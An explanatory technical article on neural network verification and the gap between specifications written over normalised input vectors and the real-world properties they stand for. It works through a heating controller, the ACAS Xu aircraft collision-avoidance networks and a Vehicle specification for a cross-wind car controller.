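# The embedding gap: how neural network specifications written over numeric inputs differ from the real-world properties they stand for

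## What a verifier proves and what the property was meant to say

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that whenever a trained network's input numbers are within certain limits, its outputs stay within certain other limits. The people who want the proof usually care about something else, such as the position of a car on a road or the meaning of a sentence, which other software converts into numbers before the network receives it. The embedding gap is the mismatch between the numbers in the proof and the things they stand for. Because of this gap, a proof can be mathematically correct and still not cover the situations that led someone to ask for it.

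### Networks, regions and queries

A trained neural network is a fixed function f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ that takes a list, or vector, of m numbers and returns a vector of n numbers. The space of all vectors of length m is the network's input space. A typical network alternates weighted sums, whose weights come from training, with a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, an image classifier for ten kinds of object takes a few numbers per pixel and returns ten scores, and its answer is the kind with the highest score.

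Testing runs this function on one vector at a time, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives as the reason why testing cannot suffice for avionics or medical diagnosis. A verifier is a program that deals with a whole region of the input space at once, usually one with infinitely many vectors in it. The user supplies a precondition P, which marks out the region, and a postcondition Q, which describes the acceptable outputs. The claim to prove is:

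for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

Verifiers check this claim by searching for a counterexample, a vector x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q. The user therefore has to describe what must not happen. If the search problem has no solution, it is "unsatisfiable" and the claim holds.

Such a question to a verifier is called a query. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example in VNN-LIB, the common file format for queries. The network is stored in a separate ONNX file. It has ten inputs and two outputs, and the query has three conditions: the third input is at least 0, the third input is at most 1, and the second output is at most 0.5. If no input vector meets all three, then the second output exceeds 0.5 whenever the third input is between 0 and 1, whatever the other nine inputs are. Nothing in the query file indicates what the third input measures, which could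 be a temperature or the brightness of a pixel.

Most regions used in practice have simple shapes. For local robustness, the standard example of a property, the user picks one vector x₀ with a known correct class and requires the same class for every vector within a distance ε of it. That region is an ε-ball, or an ε-cube if each coordinate may change independently by at most ε. A hyper-rectangle is more general because each coordinate gets its own lower and upper bound.

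In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) distinguish two ways of answering a query. The first translates the network and the property into one logical formula and gives it to a solver. Each ReLU has two cases (its input is negative or it isn't), and the solver has to rule out every combination. This method is exact and produces counterexamples, but it can be very slow. The second, abstract interpretation, passes the region through the network layer by layer as a simple geometric shape, overestimating its size at each step so that it includes every possible output. If the final shape lies inside the acceptable outputs, the property is proved. If the shape lies partly outside, the result is inconclusive, because the part outside may come only from the accumulated overestimation. Current tools combine the two methods.

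For the most popular kinds of network and property, deciding whether the property holds is NP-complete, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes, and the worst-case running time grows with the number of nonlinear units. A verifier may therefore also answer "unknown" or run out of time. Even so, the problems given to verifiers have become large. One set of queries in the field's annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), concerns an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs.

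### From the world to vectors and back

Suppose a network controls the heating in a pump room based on the temperature, between 0 and 40 °C, and whether the window is closed or open. The set of all such situations, described in terms people understand, is the problem space, and it is what a property is about. The network takes only numbers as input, so a few lines of code, the embedding function e, divide the temperature by 40 and write 0 for a closed window and 1 for an open one. For example, e turns "8 °C, window closed" into the vector (0.2, 0). The network computes a score from this vector, and an unembedding function u translates the score into "heater on" if it is positive and "heater off" otherwise.

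Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, set up the general case in the same way. They treat the chain u ∘ f ∘ e (first e, then f, then u) as one component of a larger conventional program s. The user ultimately wants a property Ψ to hold of the whole program. In the pump room, Ψ might be that the pipes never freeze. Proving Ψ involves two other properties. The solution property Φ describes the component in terms of the problem space, in this case that the heater is on whenever the room is at 10 °C or below. The network property Ξ describes the network alone and is stated only in terms of its input and output numbers, in this case that the score is positive for every vector in some region. The proof then splits into three lemmas.

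- The system is safe if the solution property holds: for every h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)).
- The solution property follows from the network property: for every network g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).
- The trained network has the network property: Ξ(f).

This division of labour is attractive because only the last lemma mentions the actual network f, so retraining the network means redoing only that lemma.

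Engineers can prove the safety of the system in an interactive theorem prover such as Agda, where a person writes the proof and the machine checks each step. Such provers have been used on conventional software for decades, but they are impractical for proving Ξ(f). According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified purely inside one has a few hundred neurons. Network verifiers can handle up to millions of neurons, so engineers use them to prove the last lemma.

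Neither kind of tool suits the remaining lemma, the middle one. To prove it in an interactive prover, someone must first write Ξ in that prover, but Ξ can range over hundreds of thousands of inputs, none of which means anything by itself to the person writing. Verifier queries consist of comparisons and simple arithmetic over the network's own inputs and outputs, so they cannot express whatever code e and u contain. Verifiers also work over continuous ranges, whereas some real-world properties are discrete, such as whether a window is open or closed.

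Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition show ways around this. One checks whether networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid give predictions that respect the grid's physical constraints. Checking those constraints requires sines and cosines, which the query format lacks, so the proposers built the check into the network file as extra layers. This brings part of the mapping into what is verified. The other benchmark concerns a database index in which a first network chooses which of several others to run. The proposers describe that switching step as inconvenient or unsupported in verification, and trained one larger network to replace the whole tree. The proof therefore applies to a network that was not part of the original system.

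### Three uses of one term

Daggitt and colleagues coined "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to prove the middle lemma and connect a verifier's result with a larger proof about the system. In this sense, the gap is a shortage of tools, and a better specification language could close it, at least where e and u are simple enough to write down. Their language, Vehicle, is an attempt to do so.

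Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, keep the three lemmas but emphasize a mathematical fact. Ξ is about continuous vectors, but real data have structure, including switches and categories, so most vectors correspond to no real input. In their example, an answer of "Yes" or "No" becomes 0.0 or 1.0. An exact query would require the number to be one or the other, but each such constraint makes verification take much more computation. The usual solution is to allow the entire range from 0 to 1, which includes values such as 0.97 that mean neither yes nor no.

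For language, *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses "embedding gap" for the same mathematical fact, that many vectors correspond to no sentence, and also for mistakes by the encoder, the program that turns sentences into vectors. An encoder should place sentences with similar meanings close together. It is itself a product of machine learning, and it sometimes places dissimilar sentences close together too, an error that no specification language can repair.

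These uses are compatible, but they call for different remedies, and a paper that claims to have bridged the gap may have addressed only one of them. The embedding gap also differs from what Cordeiro and colleagues call the implementation gap, which arises because many verifiers use exact real arithmetic while the running network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results.

### When a proof carries over

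Let M be the set of real inputs that the property is meant to cover, e(M) the set of their vectors, and R the region in the query. A proof over R carries over to M if e(M) lies inside R and u turns every output that satisfies the postcondition into an acceptable result. For any input p in M, the vector e(p) lies in R, so the proof guarantees that f(e(p)) satisfies the postcondition, and u then turns that output into an acceptable result.

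In the pump room, M consists of all situations at 10 °C or below, with the window in either state. Dividing the temperature by 40 gives a first coordinate from 0 to 0.25, and the second coordinate is 0 or 1, so e(M) is two parallel line segments. The natural choice for R is the rectangle between them, with x₁ from 0 to 0.25 and x₂ from 0 to 1. This rectangle contains both segments, so the test succeeds and the middle lemma can be proved in one line of arithmetic.

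Suppose an engineer instead takes the temperature range from last winter's log, where the readings under 10 °C go down to 2 °C, so the rectangle starts at x₁ = 0.05. Consider a badly trained network whose score is x₁ − 0.04. Over this rectangle the score is never below 0.01, so a verifier will prove the property. At 1 °C, however, x₁ = 0.025, the score is −0.015, and the heater stays off when heat is most needed. A room at 1 °C is an uncovered input, meaning that the property was supposed to include it but its vector lies outside the region. The proof is correct for the region, but the verifier's output doesn't show that the region leaves this input out.

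Go back to the full rectangle and take a better network:

score = max(0, x₂ − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x₂) − max(0, x₁).

When x₂ is 0 or 1, the first two terms add up to 0.5, so for every real situation the score is 0.5 minus the temperature divided by 40. The heater runs below 20 °C and stays off above it, exactly as its owner wants. Yet the verifier will reject the network and may return a vector such as (0.2, 0.5), where the score is −0.2. This vector represents a room at 8 °C with a window coded halfway between closed and open, but the window sensor never outputs 0.5. The vector is a meaningless point, one that lies in the region although no real input produces it. As a counterexample, it prevents the verifier from proving a property that holds for every real input. Splitting the query in two, one with x₂ = 0 and one with x₂ = 1, would solve the problem. With twenty switches in place of one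 window, the same remedy would take more than a million queries.

Meaningless points are the norm with richer inputs. Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a classifier for handwritten digits and used a verifier to check whether it is always confident when it answers 0 or 9. The counterexamples were images of pure noise. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues more generally that when a property covers the entire input space, counterexamples often lie outside the data the network will meet and are then of little value. In the power-grid benchmark, the allowed changes in electrical load do not exactly match physical laws, as its proposers acknowledge. Casadio and colleagues, by contrast, write that for images every point in the space corresponds to a valid image. This is true in the sense that a screen can display any grid of pixel values, but an image that is valid in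 this sense need not show a digit.

Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that a specification should cover only inputs the network will actually encounter, since there is no reason to require particular behaviour on other inputs. This seems right as long as inputs reach the network only through e. But someone who can feed vectors to the network directly can also feed it meaningless ones, so a specification that addresses this threat should cover the noise images too.

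The containment test does not catch the remaining failure. Suppose the owner of the pump room changes the rule so that the heater must stay off when the window is open. M is now the set of cold rooms with a closed window, where the heater must run, and e(M) shrinks to a single segment at x₂ = 0. If the engineer keeps the old rectangle, it still contains e(M), and a proof still carries over to M. But the rectangle also contains a wrongly included input, (0.2, 1), which represents a room at 8 °C with an open window, where the right answer is now "off". A proof over the rectangle would certify that the heater runs there. Worse, a network that follows the new rule perfectly would fail verification, with a counterexample at which its answer is correct.

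This would be easy to spot in a heating controller, but it is much harder to see with sentences. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a chatbot must recognise when a user wants to know whether it is human. The region is supposed to hold variants of one such question, from a user who likes to chat to humans. When asked for a rephrasing, the language model Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which has nothing to do with whether the chatbot is a machine. If the encoder places this sentence inside the region, a successful proof guarantees that the chatbot will misread it. If an encoder maps two sentences with different right answers to the same vector, no region or network can separate them.

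How to check containment depends on M and e. When M has exact bounds and e is a formula, as in the pump room, containment can be checked by proof. Usually M has no exact bounds. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will receive in operation mostly have no precise mathematical definition, so the common practice is to draw a small region around each training example and hope that new inputs fall into one of them. One can then measure containment by taking real inputs that were not used to draw the regions, running them through e, and counting how many land inside. Casadio and colleagues did this for sentences and found that smaller regions are easier to verify, but fewer unseen sentences fall into them.

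## Aircraft collision avoidance: physical units and discrete values turned into numbers

Unlike most real systems, ACAS Xu is almost as easy to describe exactly as the pump room. This collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft advises an aircraft whether to turn when another one, the intruder, is nearby. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. They were concerned that this was too large for certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing the table with neural networks, which need less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a new verifier on a prototype of these networks. Researchers have used the networks as a benchmark ever since, including in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe.

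Each network receives five measurements: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (carry on as before), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right (1.5 or 3 degrees per second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the software formulated nine properties for these networks. Katz and colleagues list ten.

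### Property 1, from a sentence to a query

Property 1 covers an intruder that is distant and much slower than the own aircraft. The score for "clear of conflict" must then not exceed a fixed threshold, because a higher score means a worse choice and there is nothing to avoid. Katz and colleagues set the conditions at a distance of at least 55,947.691 ft, an own speed of at least 1,145 ft/s and an intruder speed of at most 60 ft/s, and they set the score limit at 1500. The remaining limits come from each input's range, which MathWorks lists in its documentation of the networks.

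The networks, however, take scaled numbers rather than feet. Before training, the designers subtracted a mean from each input and divided the result by a range, so that all five inputs would be of similar size. The software has to do the same with every new measurement, and this step is the embedding function e. The original network files list these means and ranges above the weights.

| Input | Full range | Subtract | Divide by | Property 1 | Network's numbers |
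|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 to 60,760 ft | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | at least 55,947.691 ft | 0.6 to 0.6799 |
| Direction of intruder | −π to π rad | 0 | 2π | any | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Heading of intruder | −π to π rad | 0 | 2π | any | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 650 | 1,100 | at least 1,145 ft/s | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Intruder speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 600 | 1,200 | at most 60 ft/s | −0.5 to −0.45 |

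For the distance, the calculation is

(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 36,156.6 / 60,261 = 0.6.

The output needs the same treatment. The unembedding function u multiplies the network's raw output by 373.94992 and adds 7.518884 to get the score, so the threshold of 1500 corresponds to a raw output of

(1500 − 7.518884) / 373.94992 ≈ 3.9911.

In VNN-LIB, with inputs X_0 to X_4 and Y_0 as the output for "clear of conflict", the property becomes the following six lines, with values rounded to four decimals. The last line describes the forbidden outcome, as a query requires.

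```
(assert (and (<= 0.6 X_0) (<= X_0 0.6799)))
(assert (and (<= -0.5 X_1) (<= X_1 0.5)))
(assert (and (<= -0.5 X_2) (<= X_2 0.5)))
(assert (and (<= 0.45 X_3) (<= X_3 0.5)))
(assert (and (<= -0.5 X_4) (<= X_4 -0.45)))
(assert (>= Y_0 3.9911))
```

### What a reader of the file cannot see

These lines don't show that X_0 is a distance or that it was originally in feet. This matters because two versions of the networks are in circulation. The competition's version needs its inputs and outputs shifted and rescaled, as MathWorks points out, but the other does not. Queries also come in scaled and unscaled forms. A test log in the repository of Frama-C, a program analysis project, shows the same Property 1 with a lower limit of 55,947.691 on a variable named x3.

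If a network expects feet, the six lines above describe an intruder about seven inches away that is flying at a negative speed. Every point in the region is meaningless, and the region includes none of the encounters the property was about. The verifier will still return an answer, and if that answer is "proved", nothing in it will reveal the mistake. The meaning of the output can also change. MathWorks multiplies the scores by −1 in its worked example, so Property 1 there requires the score to be above a threshold.

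Katz and colleagues do not explain how the constants were chosen. The distance limit of 55,947.691 ft is exactly 0.6 in the network's normalised inputs, and the two speed limits are exactly 0.45 and −0.45. Someone seems to have picked round numbers in the input space and converted them to physical units afterwards. If so, a different normalisation would have led to a different definition of "distant".

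Small errors in the constants are just as hard to notice. CAISAR, a platform that translates one specification for several verifiers, includes an ACAS Xu example that names all the inputs and contains the normalisation formulas (the next section discusses this approach). The example uses 19,791.0 as the mean distance, where the network file has 19,791.091. Its region therefore starts at 0.6000015 instead of 0.6, which leaves out encounters in a strip about an inch wide. An inch is harmless at a distance of more than ten miles, but a typo of a thousand feet in the same constant would be no easier to spot in the resulting query.

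Normalisation also determines what counts as a small change. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around five points, allowing every input to change by up to the same number, δ. They give no units for δ, but the use of one number for both feet and radians suggests that it applies to normalised inputs. If so, δ = 0.025 permits a change of 1,507 ft in distance, 9 degrees in each angle, 27.5 ft/s in own speed and 30 ft/s in intruder speed. If δ applied to the physical values, it would permit a change of only a third of an inch in distance and 1.4 degrees in each angle. The verifier proved all five points robust at 0.025 and found counterexamples for two of them at 0.05.

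Three points were robust even at δ = 0.1, which on the normalised reading is more than a mile in distance and 36 degrees in angle. If an encounter calls for a different turn when the intruder is 36 degrees further round, the cube contains inputs that should not be in it, and the proof certifies bad advice for them.

### Forty-five networks in place of two inputs

The full system has seven inputs. The two missing from the table are the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically. The designers reduced this time to nine values (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds) and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations.

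This removes both discrete inputs from the verification problem. No network has an input for the previous advice, so no query can contain a value halfway between "weak left" and "strong right". But a property that should hold for every combination of the discrete values needs 45 queries. For Property 1, Katz and colleagues' verifier proved 41 of them in about 110 hours and timed out on the other four.

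The choice of network is now part of e, and the queries don't specify it. The time until loss of vertical separation is a continuous quantity, so code must decide which network handles a value of 50 seconds. If a property is proved on all 45 networks, the proof applies whichever one the code picks. But Katz and colleagues checked Property 3, which concerns an intruder straight ahead, on only 42. They left out the networks for 60, 80 and 100 seconds with "clear of conflict" as the previous advice. After that advice, the proof covers an encounter at 50 seconds only if the code picks the 40-second network rather than the 60-second one.

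### Letting a switch take every value from 0 to 1

Training a network for every combination is unusual. More often, one network receives the switch as an input and the query allows the whole interval from 0 to 1, the shortcut that caused the false counterexample in the pump room. A network with a single input is enough to show the mechanism:

f(x) = relu(x − 0.5) + relu(0.5 − x).

The property is that the output is at least 0.4. At x = 0 the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5, so the property holds. At x = 1 the terms swap and the output is again 0.5. At x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so the property fails. It fails for every x strictly between 0.1 and 0.9, which is four fifths of the interval, even though it holds at 0 and 1, the only inputs that can occur. A more powerful verifier would still find this failure, because f(0.5) is 0.

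As in the pump room, a proof over the relaxed interval still covers both real values. False alarms arise only when the output dips between the two ends. If the output follows a straight line from one end to the other, its lowest value is at an end and the relaxed query gives the right answer. But training includes no examples between 0 and 1, so it does nothing to prevent a dip there. An engineer who mistakes the false alarm for a real fault may retrain the network needlessly.

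One can also put the restriction to 0 and 1 into the network file instead of splitting the query in two. If x lies between 0 and 1, then relu(x − 0.5) + relu(0.5 − x) is at least 0.5 only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Adding this sum as an extra output and requiring it to be at least 0.5 therefore excludes everything in between. The query file stays short, but the verifier now has to consider the two cases itself, and with k switches there may be 2ᵏ of them. There is no general way to avoid this extra work. Katz and colleagues prove that verification is NP-complete by turning logical formulas over true/false variables into networks, with auxiliary ReLUs meant to hold each input near 0 or 1, so switches are enough to make the problem hard.

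Categories with more than two values usually get a one-hot encoding, in which each value has its own input and exactly one input is 1. If ACAS Xu were a single network with its two discrete inputs encoded this way, they would take up 5 + 9 = 14 inputs. Letting each of these vary separately between 0 and 1 gives a cube with 2¹⁴ = 16,384 corners, of which only 45 represent a real situation. At some of the other corners, the previous advice is both "weak left" and "strong right", or has no value at all.

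Requiring the five advice inputs to add up to 1, and the nine time inputs to do the same, gives a much tighter region. Its corners are exactly the 45 real combinations, although it still contains the mixtures between them. The older version of VNN-LIB could not express such a sum. According to Ladner and colleagues, it lacked linear arithmetic constraints, and version 2.0, released in 2026, was developed partly to provide them.

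Numbering the categories is worse than giving each its own input. If 0 means "clear of conflict", 1 means "weak left" and 2 means "weak right", a region meant to cover "clear of conflict or weak right" would run from 0 to 2 and so include "weak left", a real value that the property was supposed to exclude.

Enumeration is more practical than the figure 2ᵏ suggests, at least for small networks. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks directly from descriptions of rules, without training, and then proved the networks correct on every permitted input. For a network that performs 8-bit arithmetic, they ran all 327,680 inputs in 4.5 seconds. For one that routes internet-style 32-bit addresses, they reduced about four billion addresses to roughly a million patterns and needed 23 seconds. These proofs also cover rounding,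 because the weights are simple enough for the running network to calculate without rounding errors, which is rarely true of trained networks.

One of the networks built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues combines numeric and categorical inputs, as ordinary tables of data often do. It calculates income tax from an income between $0 and $2 million and a one-hot status with two values. Only the status needs enumerating. For each status, both the tax schedule and the network's output are made of straight pieces, so the largest error must occur where two pieces meet, and only those points need checking. They proved in under five seconds that the result is never off by more than $1.90. The income limit matters even for the discrete input, because above $3.03 million the part of the network that separates the two statuses stops working. The network gives no warning of this, so they recommend that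 the calling program check the income and the encoding first.

With many switches and a large trained network, a sensible compromise is to start with the relaxed query and enumerate only where necessary. If the verifier proves that query, no others are needed. If it returns a counterexample with a switch at 0.3, one can run the network with that switch set to 0 and then to 1. A failure at either value is a real fault. If both pass, the counterexample may be a false alarm, and the next step is to split the query on that switch alone. In the toy network this takes three queries, compared with two for direct enumeration. With more switches, the number of queries depends on how the network behaves when switches are between 0 and 1.

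### Whether the feet are the right feet

For the five continuous inputs, e is easy to reverse by multiplying by the range and adding the mean, so an engineer can examine any counterexample as an encounter. Katz and colleagues found a counterexample to Property 8 that confirmed a disagreement, already seen in simulations, between a network and the original lookup table. They planned to correct it by retraining. Converting physical units into the network's numbers therefore causes little trouble as long as everyone uses the right constants. Most of the meaning is lost earlier, when the English sentence is translated into physical units.

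In Property 1, "distant" covers only the last 4,812 ft of the network's distance range. The threshold for the own aircraft's speed, 1,145 ft/s, is slightly faster than sound at sea level, and the threshold for the intruder's speed, 60 ft/s, is about 41 miles per hour. The property covers roughly one part in 5,000 of the whole input range. An intruder 50,000 ft away and flying at half the own aircraft's speed is also distant and significantly slower in any ordinary sense, but the property does not cover it.

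Property 3 requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft. Katz and colleagues' verifier proved it for all 42 networks tested. But the property covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 ft, with the own aircraft flying at at least 980 ft/s and the intruder at at least 960 ft/s, so the two close at 1,940 ft/s or more. At the same altitude they would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The property does not cover an intruder at 5,000 ft, where advice could do more good.

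The region also misses half of the head-on directions. The intruder's heading runs from −π to π, and both ends mean "straight towards us". Property 3 includes only headings of at least 3.10, so it covers a heading of 3.12 but not −3.12, which is only about 2.5 degrees away. A second query for headings between −π and −3.10 would fix this. Katz and colleagues use two intervals for the intruder's direction in Property 6, which avoids the same problem there.

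But Property 6 also has a larger gap, between its wording and its query. The wording requires "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is sufficiently far away, but the query restricts the intruder's heading to an interval 0.005 radians wide, about one part in 1,250 of all headings, and covers only one of the 45 networks. The reason may be that verification is slow. Even this small region took 50 hours to prove, and the check of Property 7, which allows the full range of every input, timed out. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout partly to the size of the region.

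Sometimes the property is wrong even as stated in words. Under Property 2, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. The verifier found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. This behaviour was later judged acceptable, which meant the property was too strict.

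None of the ten properties is about collisions. According to CAISAR's *acas xu* tutorial, a user might want to prove that no advice will ever lead to a collision, but such a guarantee depends on how both aircraft move after the advice, which a query about a single network evaluation leaves out. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Normalising these encounters and counting how many fall inside the ten regions would be a containment test, as described earlier, and would give some idea of how much of the flying the proofs cover. Katz and colleagues leave for future work the larger question of whether aircraft that follow the networks' advice avoid each other.

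## A car controller: writing the mapping into the specification

For the ACAS Xu queries, someone converted the values from feet and radians beforehand and put only the results in the file. In Vehicle, the conversion is part of the specification. The user states the property in metres and writes down how metres become network inputs, and a compiler does the arithmetic. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a neural network that steers a car in a cross-wind. None of the ACAS Xu properties was about collisions, but this example ends with a proof about the whole system, showing that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives.

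### The road, the wind and the lemma

The problem comes from a 1990 paper by Boyer, Green and Moore, who used an ordinary program as the controller. The road is straight and 6 metres wide, so the car's position must stay within 3 metres of the centre line. At each time step the wind speed shifts by at most 1, and a sensor measures the position with an error of at most 0.25. The controller receives the current and the previous sensor reading and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. In Agda, Daggitt and colleagues compute each new state from the old one:

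- new wind speed = old wind speed + wind shift
- new position = old position + old velocity + new wind speed
- new reading = new position + sensor error
- new velocity = old velocity + controller(new reading, old reading)

Only the shifts in the wind are limited, so the wind can become arbitrarily strong. The controller has no wind gauge and must infer the wind from the car's movement. Let x be the current reading and x′ the previous one. Then x − x′ is how far the car seems to have moved in the last step, through its own velocity and the wind. To return to the centre in the next step, the car must cancel this movement and move back by x. The ideal change in velocity is therefore −(x − x′) − x, or x′ − 2x.

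The network does not have to match this ideal exactly. The Agda proof needs only the following lemma about it:

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |x′| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(x, x′) + 2x − x′| < 1.25.

The number 1.25 follows from the width of the road. Let d be the difference between the network's output and the ideal. If one substitutes x′ − 2x + d into the model, the old positions, the velocity and the old wind speed all cancel, which leaves

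next position = d + wind shift − 2 × current sensor error + previous sensor error.

This is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 in absolute value, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25, and the lemma applies again. The Agda proof is an induction over the list of wind shifts and sensor errors, so it covers drives of any length. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues point out in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) that most automated tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings cover only a fixed number of steps.

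The controller lemma is the solution property Φ from the three lemmas at the start. It is stated in metres, but the network was built for inputs between 0 and 1.

### The specification in metres

Here is the property in Vehicle, rearranged and with shorter names than in the original:

```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]

now    = 0
before = 1

@network
controller : Readings -> Tensor Real [1]

normalise : Readings -> Readings
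normalise r = foreach i . (r ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

inRange : Readings -> Bool
inRange r = forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25

deviation : Readings -> Real
deviation r = controller (normalise r) ! 0 + 2 * (r ! now) - (r ! before)

@property
staysClose : Bool
staysClose = forall r . inRange r => (-1.25 < deviation r < 1.25)
```

The line after `@network` declares only that the controller takes two numbers and returns one. The user supplies the ONNX file when running the compiler. The expression `r ! i` picks entry i of a vector, and `deviation` computes d from the calculation above. The embedding function e is `normalise`, which maps readings from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1. The specification needs no unembedding function because the network's output is already the change in velocity. Everything else is in metres, so an engineer who knows the car but not the network can check it.

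Daggitt and colleagues' printed listing has three slips, corrected here using the Agda code in the same paper. They declare an index called `currentPosition` but later use `currentSensor`. They declare `safeOutput`, the condition on the deviation, as a function on network outputs, although it takes sensor readings. And they define `normalise` with `forall`, which produces true or false, instead of `foreach`, which produces the vector it needs.

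A compiler should catch all three, since one is an undefined name and the others are type errors. But Vehicle's types record a vector's length, not its units. If someone writes 10.0 instead of 8.0, or supplies feet instead of metres, the specification still passes the type check.

### Compiling it by hand

The limits on the readings become

(−3.25 + 4) / 8 = 0.09375 and (3.25 + 4) / 8 = 0.90625.

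The safety condition still mentions x and x′, which the verifier doesn't know about. Let x₀ and x₁ be the network's two inputs and y₀ its output. Solving the normalisation formula for the readings gives x = 8x₀ − 4 and x′ = 8x₁ − 4, so

y₀ + 2x − x′ = y₀ + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4.

This has to lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25, which means that y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ has to lie strictly between 2.75 and 5.25. A violation is either too low or too high, and the compiler writes one query for each case:

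- too low: 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75
- too high: −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y₀ ≤ −5.25

Both queries also restrict x₀ and x₁ to the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625. These numbers match those Daggitt and colleagues report from the compiler. If the verifier finds no solution to either query, the lemma holds.

The region is a square, and every point in it corresponds to exactly one pair of readings within 3.25 metres, so it contains no meaningless points. It also includes every reading that the lemma covers, so this mapping passes the containment test from the first section.

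### How the compiler does it

The compiler first evaluates the specification as far as it can, replacing `inRange`, `deviation` and `normalise` with their definitions until only arithmetic, logic and calls to the network remain. This step is also called normalisation, but it is unrelated to scaling inputs. The compiler then replaces each call to the network with variables for its inputs and outputs and adds equations such as x₀ = (x + 4) / 8.

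Next, the compiler has to remove the variables in metres. Where such a variable appears in an equation, the compiler solves for it and substitutes the result, as in the calculation above. This is Gaussian elimination, and it is enough for the car specification.

It is not enough if the embedding discards information. Suppose the software gave the network only the difference between the readings, z = x − x′. The equation removes x, because x = z + x′, but x′ remains. The "too high" query would then be

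−3.25 ≤ x′ ≤ 3.25, −3.25 ≤ z + x′ ≤ 3.25, and y + 2z + x′ ≥ 1.25.

Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes x′ by rewriting every condition as a lower or an upper limit on x′. A suitable x′ exists exactly when no lower limit exceeds any upper limit. The last condition gives the lower limit 1.25 − y − 2z, and the upper limits are 3.25 and 3.25 − z. Comparing this lower limit with each upper limit gives y + 2z ≥ −2 and y + z ≥ −2, and the other comparisons give −6.5 ≤ z ≤ 6.5. The same steps reduce the "too low" query to y + 2z ≤ 2 and y + z ≤ 2, with the same range for z.

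At z = 0, the "too high" query has a solution whenever y ≥ −2 and the "too low" query whenever y ≤ 2. Every output satisfies at least one of them, so no network can pass. This is the correct answer, since the only input is how far the car has moved, which does not determine where it is on the road.

Comparing every lower limit with every upper limit can produce many new conditions, for example a hundred from ten of each. Daggitt and colleagues write that the procedure becomes much more complicated when it has to stay efficient for networks with tens of thousands of inputs.

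The compiler arranges the queries in a tree whose branching points are "and" and "or". For the car, the tree has one branching point and two queries, and the property holds only if neither query has a solution. Specifications with conditions inside `if` statements, or with several calls to a network, produce larger trees.

The same specification can also be used in training. Vehicle compiles the property into a loss function that measures how badly the network violates it, and training reduces this loss together with the usual prediction error. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026), a talk on the project, describes one such translation, which assigns 0 to "true" and 1 to "false" and turns "a or b" into the product of the two values. Training on this loss makes the property more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee it, so the verifier is still needed. This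 approach helps with the embedding gap because training and verification use the same `normalise`, with no second copy that could differ.

### Back to metres, and on to Agda

Suppose the network always returns 0, so the car never reacts. The verifier might find that x₀ = 0.875 and x₁ = 0.625 solve the "too high" query, since 16 × 0.875 − 8 × 0.625 = 9. Vehicle converts this solution back with the same equations and reports readings of 3 metres now and 1 metre one step earlier. An engineer can immediately see the problem from these readings, because the car moved 2 metres in the last step and will be at 5 metres after the next one if neither the wind nor its velocity changes.

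A counterexample in metres may still pose no danger to the car. If the network's deviation d always stays below 0.5, the calculation above keeps the position within 2.25 metres and the readings within 2.5. It is therefore enough to prove that d stays below 0.5 for readings within 2.5 metres. A network that meets this condition can still fail the original lemma at a reading of 3.2 metres, which the car will never produce. The lemma covers that reading because its region is based on the width of the road, while the readings that occur depend on the network.

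Once the property is proved, the user exports it to Agda with one command. Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* includes an example of the generated file. In that file, the network is a postulate, meaning a function declared without a definition, and the property is a theorem whose proof is a call back to Vehicle. The larger proof about the road can then use this theorem like any other, without Agda having to process the queries or the network's weights.

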